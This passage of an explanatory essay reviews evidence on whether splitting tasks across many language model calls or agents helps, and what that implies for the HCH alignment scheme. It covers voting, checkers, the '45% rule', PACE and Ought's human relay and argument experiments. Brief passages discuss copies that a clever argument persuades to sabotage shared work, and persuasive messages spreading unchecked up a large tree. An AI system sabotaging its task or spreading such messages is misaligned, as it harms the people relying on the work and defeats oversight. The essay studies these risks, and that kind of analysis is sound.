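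A stronger base model can gain less from voting. Ferreira compared Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on arithmetic. The larger one was right more often (43% against 37%), but errors were more correlated between its copies (0.92 against 0.58), so any number of them would be worth at most about 1.1 independent votes.

Ferreira also tested whether weak models could together solve a task that none could solve alone. The clues were spread over documents too long for one call, so each call had to pass on what it found. The smaller model reported three facts correctly only about half the time, and failed the task once it involved more than about three clues. The larger model could pass on ten facts more often than not, but still did not solve the task reliably, because its notes grew long and its running answer drifted from round to round.

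### Mixing different models

Using different models instead of copies of one model helps less than it might seem, because different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best one alone scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

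Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same with their own models. Their best team of five different models scored 83.2%, 22 points above its average member but 3.6 points below its strongest, gpt-oss-20b. When every vote counts equally, several weak models can outvote a strong one.

Mixing models worked better for rough numerical estimates (Fermi problems), where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Averaging repeated estimates from one model reduced the error by only about 6%, because the model kept making the same misjudgement. Averaging estimates from five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave an error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.95 for the average member and 1.80 for the best. These figures are approximate because about a quarter of the reference answers were implausible.

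Even on these problems, the errors of different models are far from independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.59 between them, which makes 30 estimates equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Stronger models may not make more independent errors either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. In HCH every node is the same person, so it matters a great deal whether identical humans would share errors in the same way.

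### Checking instead of voting

Because the right answer is often among the responses, a way to recognise it could be worth more than a vote. Aksu gives the rule for a checker that accepts or rejects a proposed answer:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a base model is right only 20% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 1 to 4, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each check an answer passes triples those odds. An answer that passes three independent checks has odds of 27 to 4, so it is right about 87% of the time. The base needs about six attempts on average to produce an answer that passes all three.

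Voting would have failed here if the wrong answers had mostly been the same. Checking, by contrast, works at any base accuracy above zero, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

The checks must also be independent of one another and of the base. If all three come from the same model, they may all pass the same wrong answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for example, each rated summaries more favourably when they had been revised with its own critiques. Aksu proves that when voters' errors share a cause, the failure rate of a vote can have a minimum that adding voters cannot lower. Test suites for code and programs that check proofs are much better checkers because they don't share the model's biases, but few open-ended questions can be checked this way.

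### Giving the step to ordinary code

Designers can also ask less of a weak base model by giving it fewer steps to do. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, October 2026) does this in a 3D scene editor that takes typed requests in ordinary language. To carry out a request such as "make the left wheel red", the system has to find the right part, choose an operation and extract the value. It also has to split requests that contain several operations and, as a separate task, name parts that have no label.

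At first the models did all of this. Then Gowda wrote ordinary code to find the parts, choose the operations and split the requests, using the model for these steps only in ambiguous cases. The model still extracted the values, with the code's results in its prompt, and did all the labelling. The study tested nine models, from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude Fable 5.1, without training any of them for the task.

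| Subtask | Test items | Qwen 0.5B, before | Qwen 0.5B, after | Claude Fable 5.1, before | Claude Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the part | 22 | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choose the operation | 22 | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Extract the values | 22 | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Split several operations | 13 | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Name unlabelled parts | 9 | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

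The smallest model's accuracy at finding parts rose from 5% to 91%. Eight of the nine models ended with that same score because the code was now giving nearly all the answers. For the same reason, the strongest model got worse at choosing operations. It had been right on all 22 items, while the code was right on 19.

Much of the small model's trouble was in formatting its answers. Before the change, 51 of its 88 outputs contained no operation that the software could read. Afterwards, the software could read every output, and the average length fell from 1,385 tokens to 26.

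Labelling was the only task done entirely by the model, and stronger models still did better at it. The 0.5-billion-parameter model named 6 of the 9 parts correctly, the 14-billion-parameter model named 8, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named all 9. The trend is uneven, and the whole gap is three items. The samples are small throughout, most of the results for the Claude models come from a single run, and all of them come from one editor.

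The gain in the other tasks came from a person's work, not from extra calls to the model. The code can find a part only if somebody has already labelled it, and labelling is what a weak base does worst. Gowda says the method suits material with named objects and a fixed list of operations, such as files, databases and web pages. It doesn't obviously extend to writing or to scenes without labels.

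## Do stronger models gain more from decomposition, or less?

Results so far are mixed on whether decomposition helps weak or strong models more. One hypothesis is that the gains shrink as the base model improves, because a good enough model can do the whole task in one call. This fits factored verification, which added ten points for GPT-3.5 and less than one for GPT-4. Another hypothesis is that the gains grow, because only a strong base model can split a task and combine the answers well. This fits SCAN, where the strongest of three models gained most from least-to-most prompting, and OOLONG-Pairs, where every extra level of recursion helped GPT-5 but not Qwen3-Coder.

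Both could be true of different stretches of the same curve, with gains that rise from a floor and later fall. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. In one long call, each step fails twice as often as it would in a short, fresh call. A tree avoids that, but it needs 10 extra steps for splitting and combining, and 5% of the time the split loses something essential, however good the model is. If errors are independent, the success rates are:

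| Chance that a step fails in a fresh call | One call | Tree | Gain from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.9 points |
| 3% | 29.0% | 38.1% | 9.1 points |
| 1% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 3.5 points |
| 0.2% | 92.3% | 89.5% | −2.8 points |

The weakest model fails with or without decomposition. The strongest makes so few errors that the 5% loss from splitting outweighs any errors the tree removes. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change which model gains most, but any loss from splitting that doesn't shrink as the model improves will eventually exceed the benefit.

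### The floor in very small models

*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows the low end of the curve clearly, using image generators trained from scratch with no text input rather than language models. The researchers print a question on a blank canvas, and the model redraws the canvas with one more step of working. Each new picture becomes the next input, until the model writes a final answer. A second set of models, with the same architecture, data and training, learned to draw the answer directly.

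| Parameters | Word problems solved step by step | Word problems solved directly |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 3.7% | About 1% |
| 33 million | 47.8% | 1.1% |
| 130 million | 78.6% | 1.2% |

Writing out the steps barely helped the smallest model but was essential to the largest. Chu and colleagues explain that intermediate steps help only once a model can carry out each one reliably. The jump in the table can come from a much smoother improvement in per-step accuracy. If every problem took four steps and errors were independent, scores of 3.7%, 47.8% and 78.6% would mean per-step success rates of 44%, 83% and 94%. On a mixture of other text tasks, the measured error per step fell steadily with size, from 17.4% at 7.6 million parameters to 3.7% at 458 million. At that rate, halving the error takes about seven times as many parameters.

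Here one model draws a chain of pictures with the question always on the canvas, and it never delegates part of the problem to another call. The result is therefore about the minimum ability a model needs to benefit from working in steps. A tree of calls should require more ability, because the base model must also split the problem and combine the answers. Among full-sized language models, recursion hurt Qwen3-30B-A3B and helped the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, so the weaker model was probably still below the minimum for that kind of tree.

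The floor also depends on step size, which a model can learn to change. When Chu and colleagues continued training two models with reinforcement learning on arithmetic expressions, both learned to do less in each picture, especially the smaller one. The 33-million-parameter model went from 3.3 pictures per problem to 4.5, and the 130-million-parameter model went from 3.4 to 4.0.

### The 45% rule

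The most systematic evidence on the upper end of the curve comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a paper by researchers at Google and MIT that *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published under the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They compared a single agent, meaning one model that reasons, uses tools and reads the results in a loop, with four kinds of team:

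- **Independent.** The agents work alone, and the system pools their outputs.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised.** The agents send messages directly to one another.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

The centralised team is the closest to HCH, where copies report only to whoever asked them. The researchers tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that covered web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The single agent and the teams had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to split that budget between them.

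The largest gain was 80.8%, from centralised teams on financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts of a question at the same time. This is a relative change, so it would take a score of 35% to 63%. The largest loss was 70.0%, from independent teams on the planning game, where each move depends on the ones before it. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on that game, by at least 39%. By the researchers' measure, centralised teams amplified errors 4.4 times, compared with 17.2 times for independent teams, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

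Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents stopped paying once a single agent passed about 45% on a task. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results at once. Leaving out its other terms, the part that concerns the number of agents is:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average)

The effect reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, or a score of about 45%. Both numbers in the ratio are estimates, and the threshold is sensitive to small errors in the numerator. If the true numerator were 0.08 instead of 0.04, the threshold would be twice as far above the average.

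The rule applies to a model's score on a particular task, not its general strength. A strong model may score above 45% on one benchmark and far below it on a harder one, so as models improve, the point at which splitting helps moves to harder tasks but doesn't disappear. The rule may also partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, since there were only six, and the tasks on which single agents scored badly might happen to be the ones that divide well.

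The statistical support for the rule is weak too. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the term behind it is no longer significant after the original researchers' correction for related configurations. Kim and colleagues offer the threshold as a practical guide rather than a law. In their check, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only 20 tasks.

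### A test with simulated customers

None of the six benchmarks involved a user. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in October 2026 on a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Another model plays the customer, who reveals information gradually and sometimes asks for things that company policy forbids. The agent succeeds if the company's records, or the customer's phone, end up in the right state.

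Their team had three agents built from the same model. An orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the records, and a third advised on policy. They tested six models, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to Gemini 3 Flash, in about 7,950 conversations. They measured how many tokens the single agent wrote per conversation and gave the three agents together up to four times as many.

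The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 model-company pairings that passed the study's checks, and tied in the other. Its average loss in the main analysis was 28 points. In the two pairings where the 45% rule predicts a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points, and even with no limit on tokens it at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the usual cost.

The tie came from a pairing close to 45%. When a different model played the customer, the team gained 10 points there. Since changing the simulated customer can move the threshold, it is hard to apply to real customers.

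To test whether weaker models gain more, Yang and Shi had to avoid a bias caused by chance variation in scores. Suppose a single agent and a team would each solve half of all tasks on average, and the team scores 50% on a test. If the single agent gets lucky and scores 60%, the team seems to lose 10 points, and if it is unlucky and scores 40%, the team seems to gain 10. Plotting the gain against the single agent's score would then make weaker agents seem to gain more, even though the differences are due only to luck. Comparisons across models in other studies can have the same bias when each score is based on few questions.

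Yang and Shi therefore measured each model's strength on companies other than the one under test. The gain changed by −0.41 points for each extra point of strength, the direction the first hypothesis predicts. But the 95% interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so the data are compatible with a steep fall, no relation or a moderate rise. Differences between pairings of model and company were large enough to obscure any trend.

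The study has a serious limitation, which its researchers report. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the records agent's tools, and the records agent altered about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes when carrying them out. A better-built team would probably have lost by less. Still, the same failure occurs in trees of isolated calls. The agent that split the work lacked information that the answering agent had, and a stronger model in the same position would have lacked it too.

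Other results that Yang and Shi cite fit a curve in which the gain from decomposition rises and then falls as models get stronger. Li and colleagues (2026) found a floor below which small models fail to collaborate, and Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of a team shrinks as its models improve. These findings come from different tasks and systems, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment that ran the same tree with models ranging from that floor to the point where the gain saturates.

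### More agents, or only more computation?

A team of five agents that confer for two rounds makes ten calls. If it beats one call, the credit may belong to the conferring or simply to the extra calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two by comparing a team with a single model that spends as much computation, for instance by answering many times and taking a vote. The paper calculates how many independent answers the tokens of one debate would buy:

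independent answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With K = 5, T = 2 and r = 0.5, a debate uses as many tokens as 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 independent answers. The agents' own answers account for ten of these, and reading one another's answers accounts for the other ten.

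In one of the studies that PACE re-examines, whether debate helps depends on the baseline. A single call averaged 67.0% across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, and a debate among five copies of the model averaged 71.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over five independent answers averaged 74.7%. The debate began with those same five answers, so the extra round of discussion lowered the average by 3.2 points.

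The pattern held across nine studies and 516 configurations. A team beat a single call in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could vote over several answers. Only 15 of those 53 advantages had been larger than chance would explain. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models given votes or matched budgets. Reasoning models lost less from teamwork (2.8 points) than ordinary models did (5.3 points).

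The average does not represent multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical by design and much of the evidence concerns debates, in which every agent gets the same question. A tree that gives each call a different piece of a long document can gain from shorter inputs, a benefit PACE did not test. Its results apply most directly to the short questions in the least-to-most and self-ask experiments, where everything fits in one prompt.

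Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a reason why saturation might happen at all. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, discussion corrects (1 − p) × a of them and misleads p × b. The two are equal at:

break-even accuracy = a / (a + b)

If wrong agents improve 20% of the time (a) and right agents give way 10% of the time (b), discussion helps agents that are right less than 67% of the time and hurts those that are right more often. A break-even point of 45% would mean that right agents give way slightly more readily than wrong agents improve. Because a and b vary with the task, the model and the way the agents confer, the formula makes capability saturation plausible but gives no reason to expect the same threshold everywhere. PACE re-examines 18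 of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, on software repair and command-line tasks. The centralised team was ahead in only five of them and trailed by 4.2 points on average.

Conferring can in principle help when each agent holds different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice between four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one, so no agent had all the evidence unless the others shared theirs.

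| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One call that reads all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Five agents, each with part of the evidence, who debate | 18.2% |
| The same debate, with messages taken from unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| A vote over 30 calls, each with part of the evidence | 1.0% |
| Random choice among the four | 25.0% |

The debate beat the vote by a wide margin, so the agents passed some information on, but they still did worse than guessing. They mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A stronger model did not fix this. DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters answered all 50 questions correctly when it saw all the evidence, and none when the evidence was divided. Private reasoning that the other agents could not read made up 94% of its text. A model can therefore be good at solving a problem but bad at telling others what they need to know, and a tree depends on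 both skills.

### An argument from 2023

Researchers disagreed about this question well before these measurements. In 2023 Christiano argued in a post that more public information about what language models can do would reduce the risks from AI. Part of his case was that agents made of language model calls are relatively safe, because people can understand the small tasks each call does and what passes between the calls. If such agents work well, the world can reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models.

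Oliver Habryka, who runs an online AI safety forum, objected in the comments that splitting tasks this way barely improved any current model's performance. His example was Auto-GPT, an early program in which a model set tasks for itself. He distinguished good prompting, which gets a model to think more productively within a call, from factored cognition, which starts a separate process for a subproblem and passes its answer back up. He knew of no task, except contrived ones, on which factored cognition beat good prompting. He also expected companies to get better agents by training them on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, and expected the reasoning that models write out to move inside the model.

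Christiano replied that chain of thought, simple decomposition and tool use were already important. He agreed that more complex agents added only a little so far, but he expected that to change. He had no strong view on elaborate decomposition unless context length became a serious limit. He gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context (called isolation here) would clearly help about as much as chain of thought.

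Another participant offered Voyager as an example. It is a program that plays Minecraft using a language model and ordinary code. Its developers had removed its parts one at a time and found that they mattered. Habryka agreed that it was a good example, but suspected that a company with full access to the model would have used training instead. The same participant thought the gap between such programs and trained models might matter for a while, but would plausibly mostly close at some level of capability.

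On short questions, later evidence favours Habryka. In Radhakrishnan's tests, answering subquestions in isolation was less accurate than chain of thought, and most of the advantages that PACE re-examined were small or disappeared against a fair baseline. Separate calls did help on a natural task, checking summaries claim by claim, but mainly for the weaker model.

On long inputs, Christiano's exception turned out to be the important case. GPT-5 gained 12 points on OOLONG by passing pieces of a list to fresh calls instead of reading the whole list in one call. That is similar to many gains from chain of thought, and the task is fairly natural. The financial analysis in Kim's study is another example, and there the single agent had the same computing budget as the team.

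The forecast about training has also held up in part. Models can now be taught when to split a task by training them on whole runs, as Zhang and colleagues did with their recursive models. This weakens the safety argument for decomposition, because people no longer choose the split. Models have also learned to do a little more reasoning without writing it down, though the best were still near chance on four-step questions.

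### Teams with a reliable checker

The customer service team and the debates had no reliable way to tell good changes from bad ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names an outside verifier as one condition under which conferring could help, provided the single model in the comparison gets the same verifier. The evidence for this is still thin. In an exploratory test on 80 Python problems, in which the agents held different evidence and a verifier checked their work, debate scored 8.7 points higher than a version with irrelevant messages, but the interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8.

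In the formula for discussion, a verifier that rejects bad changes lowers the rate at which right answers turn wrong. If it accepted 90% of good changes and 5% of bad ones, the break-even point in the earlier example would rise from 67% to 97%. If it never accepted a bad change, the break-even point would be 100%, and further work could only help, however strong the agents were initially.

Teams of strong agents have completed projects far beyond any one agent's horizon. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A month later the company Axiom Math announced the same for the classification of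 finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Formal proof also avoids much of the isolation problem. A formal lemma states everything it assumes, so an agent can prove it without seeing the rest of the project, and another agent can use it without reading the proof.

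A proof checker cannot choose lemmas, determine whether they are useful, or check that a formal statement means what its author intended. If an agent defines a term incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and someone who understands the mathematics has to catch the error.

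## What do these results imply about the humans in HCH?

Nobody can run HCH with people, so anyone who wants to learn about it from language models has to argue by analogy. The argument needs three premises:

1. A single call to a model is enough like a person at a node.
2. The test tasks are enough like the questions that people would bring to HCH.
3. The trees in the experiments are enough like the tree in HCH.

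If all three hold, a person's ability should limit HCH much as a model's ability limits its tree. None of them holds exactly, but a mismatch can weaken an optimistic conclusion without weakening a pessimistic one. For example, suppose researchers specify how to split a task. If the tree succeeds, that is only weak evidence that HCH would, because the people in HCH must find the split themselves. If the tree fails even with that help, HCH could do better only if people are better than models at the remaining work.

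### People and models as nodes

A person in Ought's version of the tree has 15 minutes and a computer, and Christiano's examples often allow an hour or a day. That is enough time to reread the question, look something up and notice that an answer makes no sense. Models often fail to detect such answers. When one of Wang's recursive runs lost the passage it was supposed to search, DeepSeek answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, while most people would have reported that the passage was missing. Models also make mistakes on steps that a careful person rarely gets wrong, such as copying a row of game pieces. The experiments therefore probably understate what a tree of people could do on mechanical work split into small steps.

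These results probably overstate how well the humans in HCH would do on work that needs specialist knowledge. GPT-5 found the beauty pageant with little work because it could already recall the name of a Filipino stew. A person knows a few fields well and has to look up the rest within the time limit, and many subjects take far longer than that to learn. Models have also been trained on accounts of how experts in many fields divide up their problems.

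The copies in HCH are all the same person, so they share a vocabulary and working habits, and one agreed way of writing subquestions would serve the whole tree. But they also share blind spots. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group made of copies of himself. If a copy turned destructive by chance one day in a million, the others would outnumber it. If a clever argument persuaded one copy to sabotage the work, it would persuade every copy that read it, and adding copies would not help. Voting among copies of a model fails for the same reason. Fortuna and Bertalanič could measure how far copies of a model share their errors, but this is hard to measure for a person, because people remember questions they have already answered.

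### The tasks and the trees

Ought wants such a system to do things like explain why a character in a book acted as they did, advise someone how to invest $100,000 for the most social good, and write a paper that substantially advances research on language processing. Researchers have given models tasks similar to the first. The other two have no answer key and no standard way to split them into subtasks, while the models did best on tasks that had one or both. So the successes carry over poorly to the questions that motivated HCH.

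Differences between the trees also make the models' failures less conclusive. Ought suggests keeping every person's notes open, so that someone can later improve an old answer and flag everything that depended on it for revision. It also suggests a command that lets a person inspect a record of the whole tree to look for problems that nobody can see from a single node. Few of the model systems had anything like these features. Ought cautions, however, that checking a huge computation in small pieces may be as hard as the original problem, so the tree might already need the ability that decomposition is meant to provide.

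The largest difference between these experiments and HCH is scale. The deepest comparison with full-sized models on natural tasks stopped at three levels of calls. In HCH, if each person can ask two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels has about 10³⁰ people. Extra levels give errors more chances to spread, but they also allow strategies that no small tree can use, such as trying thousands of ways to split a problem. No experiment has come near the size needed to see which effect is stronger.

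### Ten minutes each

Experiments with people avoid the question of whether a model is a fair stand-in for a person. Ought ran one such experiment, relay programming, from September to November 2018, with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One of the easier puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared code editor and a shared document for notes before a new player took over. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

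The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. At that rate, one player could solve at least 32 puzzles in 48 hours. The comparison is unfair to the relay, though, because 15 of the 40 chains had at most five players, so work on those puzzles stopped within 50 minutes.

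The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but a one-line bug survived to the end because ten minutes was too short to find it in a large program other people had written. People may be better than models at noticing confusion, but they need time to do it. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of past attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same person made the most progress when given a self-contained task in the notes, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The players could do well-defined subtasks, but had more trouble dividing up the work and passing on what they had learned. The GPT-3 model in Zhou and colleagues' tests had similar trouble on school maths.

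Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of solving such puzzles. It hedged because it had not run a controlled comparison and because practice might have produced better strategies. The relay also resembled HCH only loosely, since the players worked one after another with the whole puzzle in front of them, and nobody received a subquestion in isolation or waited to combine several answers.

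### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next published experiment was closer to the tree. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, presented the work as a way to learn whether amplification and related schemes are viable. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked whether people who had each seen only one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. The material was 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, and each argument went through the same stages:

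1. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, choosing one that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false.
2. The expert built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotes.
3. A different expert picked quotes that counted against each step.
4. Judges each saw one step and estimated how likely the claim in it was to be true. Each step in the analysis had at least four judges.
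5. The system accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they saw the claim with quotes, and at depth 2 there was a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotes. To combine the judges' estimates, the researchers took a percentile of them and compared it with a threshold. They picked the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

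| Depth | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100% (2 of 2) | 55% |
| 1 | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| 2 | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claims guessed right on 20 of 51, so the evidence helped. Ought says the results do not show whether adding a second layer, going from depth 1 to depth 2, made a difference. Depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if steps passed independently, accepting 42% of true claims would mean each step passed about 81% of the time. Some of the rejections were probably deserved, because the experts who built the trees also made mistakes.

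The scores depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates. The best setting at depth 2 took almost the lowest estimate for each step and rejected the step if that estimate was below 23%, so one judge's strong doubt could be enough to reject a claim. Taking the median estimate, with a threshold of 75%, lowered accuracy to 55%. Judges tended to believe what they read, including most of the false claims, and the median keeps an error that most judges share, so the few who doubted were useful. This is worrying for HCH, because copies of one person would probably disagree with one another less than a group of strangers does.

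Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under another setting and found that in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer had stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Neither subclaim linked the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Zhang's language model judges also overlooked omissions when they checked an answer claim by claim.

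Twelve true claims failed, and in six of them the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, one review makes its approval clear over a paragraph about a woman's bad day, although no sentence in it praises the film. Similarly, love builds up in the novels through moments too minor for any chapter summary. A better judge at one step would not recover evidence that the quotes leave out.

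Ought concluded that judging step by step can separate some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was brittle because the judges disagreed so much. It expected larger trees and richer kinds of evidence to help, and hoped that a tree of depth 5 would be more reliable. The experiment tested how well people who each saw a single step could answer and combine, but not how well they could split, because experts who had read the whole review did the splitting.

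### The case for a threshold

In 2016 Christiano considered starting with a person's way of answering questions and repeatedly improving it by letting the person use many copies. Some ways of answering may stay out of reach however often this is repeated. If so, there is a dividing line that no amount of repetition crosses, which he called an obstruction. In these terms, the threshold claim is that people above some level of ability face no obstruction that matters.

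Rafael Harth, who wrote a sequence of posts on factored cognition, made the question more precise. Suppose a person has a problem of difficulty n and is given the answer to any slightly easier problem they ask about. How hard is the remaining work, and how fast does that difficulty grow with n? If it levels off, anyone who can do work at that level can solve problems as hard as the size of the tree allows. If it keeps growing, each person has a limit on the problems they can solve. In multiplication it barely grows, because adding up partial products is nearly as easy for ten-digit numbers as for three-digit ones. Nobody knows how fast it grows for physics research.

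Christiano is tentatively optimistic. A commenter on his *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) asked for the hardest problem that a ten-level tree could solve if each person had one day and ten queries. Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around pointers to data. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would spend their days doing, which no one in the thread answered.

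Christiano had already described the difficulty and called it a hard problem. Someone who has never seen calculus cannot come to understand general relativity in a single day. For a tree of such people to write a good textbook on the subject, the understanding has to be spread over many copies, and each sentence they write must still be correct.

He also gave an example of an obstacle that no tree can overcome, in which a person's brain contains a random rule that turns any string of zeros and ones into a single digit. The person hears the string at one digit per second, and the only way to learn the rule's output is to ask. If each copy has N seconds, the tree can never learn the output for a string of N + 1 digits, because no copy can hear the whole string. Neither intelligence nor extra copies would help, because the limit comes from the length of a person's turn.

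Translation is a realistic version of the same thing, since a fluent speaker can use their feel for a language but cannot break it into parts. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that HCH would lose such abilities. No copy would see the whole sentence, and after enough rounds the tree might translate no better than someone using a dictionary. He hopes that a person limited to the billion most common questions would still be universal, meaning that enough copies could become arbitrarily smart, but he leaves open whether they would get stuck instead.

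### The case against

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the scheme on this point. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines copies of a bright person who knows only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and disappears when the day ends. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that makes no sense without calculus. Either some copy understands the method, which takes more than a day, or the copies carry out a program that none of them understands. He doubts that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel. But he believes that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, so his objection is mostly to the short lives and modest ability. Christiano answered that they should settle it by finding simple tasks on which they disagreed and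 running the experiment.

HCH may also be unable to reproduce sudden insight. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan immediately gave a formula covering every such street. HCH could solve the original puzzle without insight. The condition is equivalent to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 copies could each try one value of n, and one would find n = 288 and x = 204. Finding the general formula is harder because someone has to think of looking for it. Harth would not count exhaustive search as a strength of HCH, because a trained model could not imitate it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagrees, and expects methods closer to brute force to become much more feasible with a billion people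 or more.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the best-known case against relying on humans to split up problems in 2022. He called his post a rant and said it gave his intuitions rather than his considered view. He argued that people who have done thinking work at a company with more than a dozen employees know that humans split problems badly, and that understanding gets lost between one person's work and another's. His example was that a business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though people could have made money for centuries by solving that problem. He took the relay experiment as confirmation. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone.

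Wentworth also described a danger that grows with the size of the tree. A person far down might send up an urgent message unrelated to the question. If it is persuasive, others pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, the messages that reach the top would be the ones best at spreading, even though everyone means well.

The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that economists explain most inefficiency in organisations by their members wanting different things, which would not be true of copies of one person. Wentworth answered that people can agree on goals without knowing what somebody else would have to give up to do a task. He had worked at startups where about 20 people shared the same goals and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house in the early pandemic, where honest housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules. They solved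 the problem by charging themselves a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

Shah pointed to another advantage of copies, which is that a tree of identical agents has to learn a new way of working only once, while in a company every employee has to learn it. The tree can therefore use a much more elaborate one. Wentworth accepted this and said that researchers should be testing it on people. Shah's argument from scale did not persuade him, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He did expect a small team of copies of himself to do far better than he does alone, though he thought they would refuse to work as a tree.

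The model experiments give evidence for both sides of this exchange. The five copies of Llama in the PACE test had no careers to protect, yet they seldom shared all their private evidence, so shared goals did not remove the information problem. Formal proof is more encouraging. Sceptics in the discussion had said they were more hopeful about splitting mathematics than anything that touches the real world, and dozens of agents have since completed formal proofs on a very large scale. A formal lemma states exactly what one worker needs from another, which a contract or a research plan seldom does. The two sides still disagree about whether other important questions would divide as cleanly, and sceptics add that a single step that nobody can split is enough to stop the whole scheme.

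### Splitting for safety

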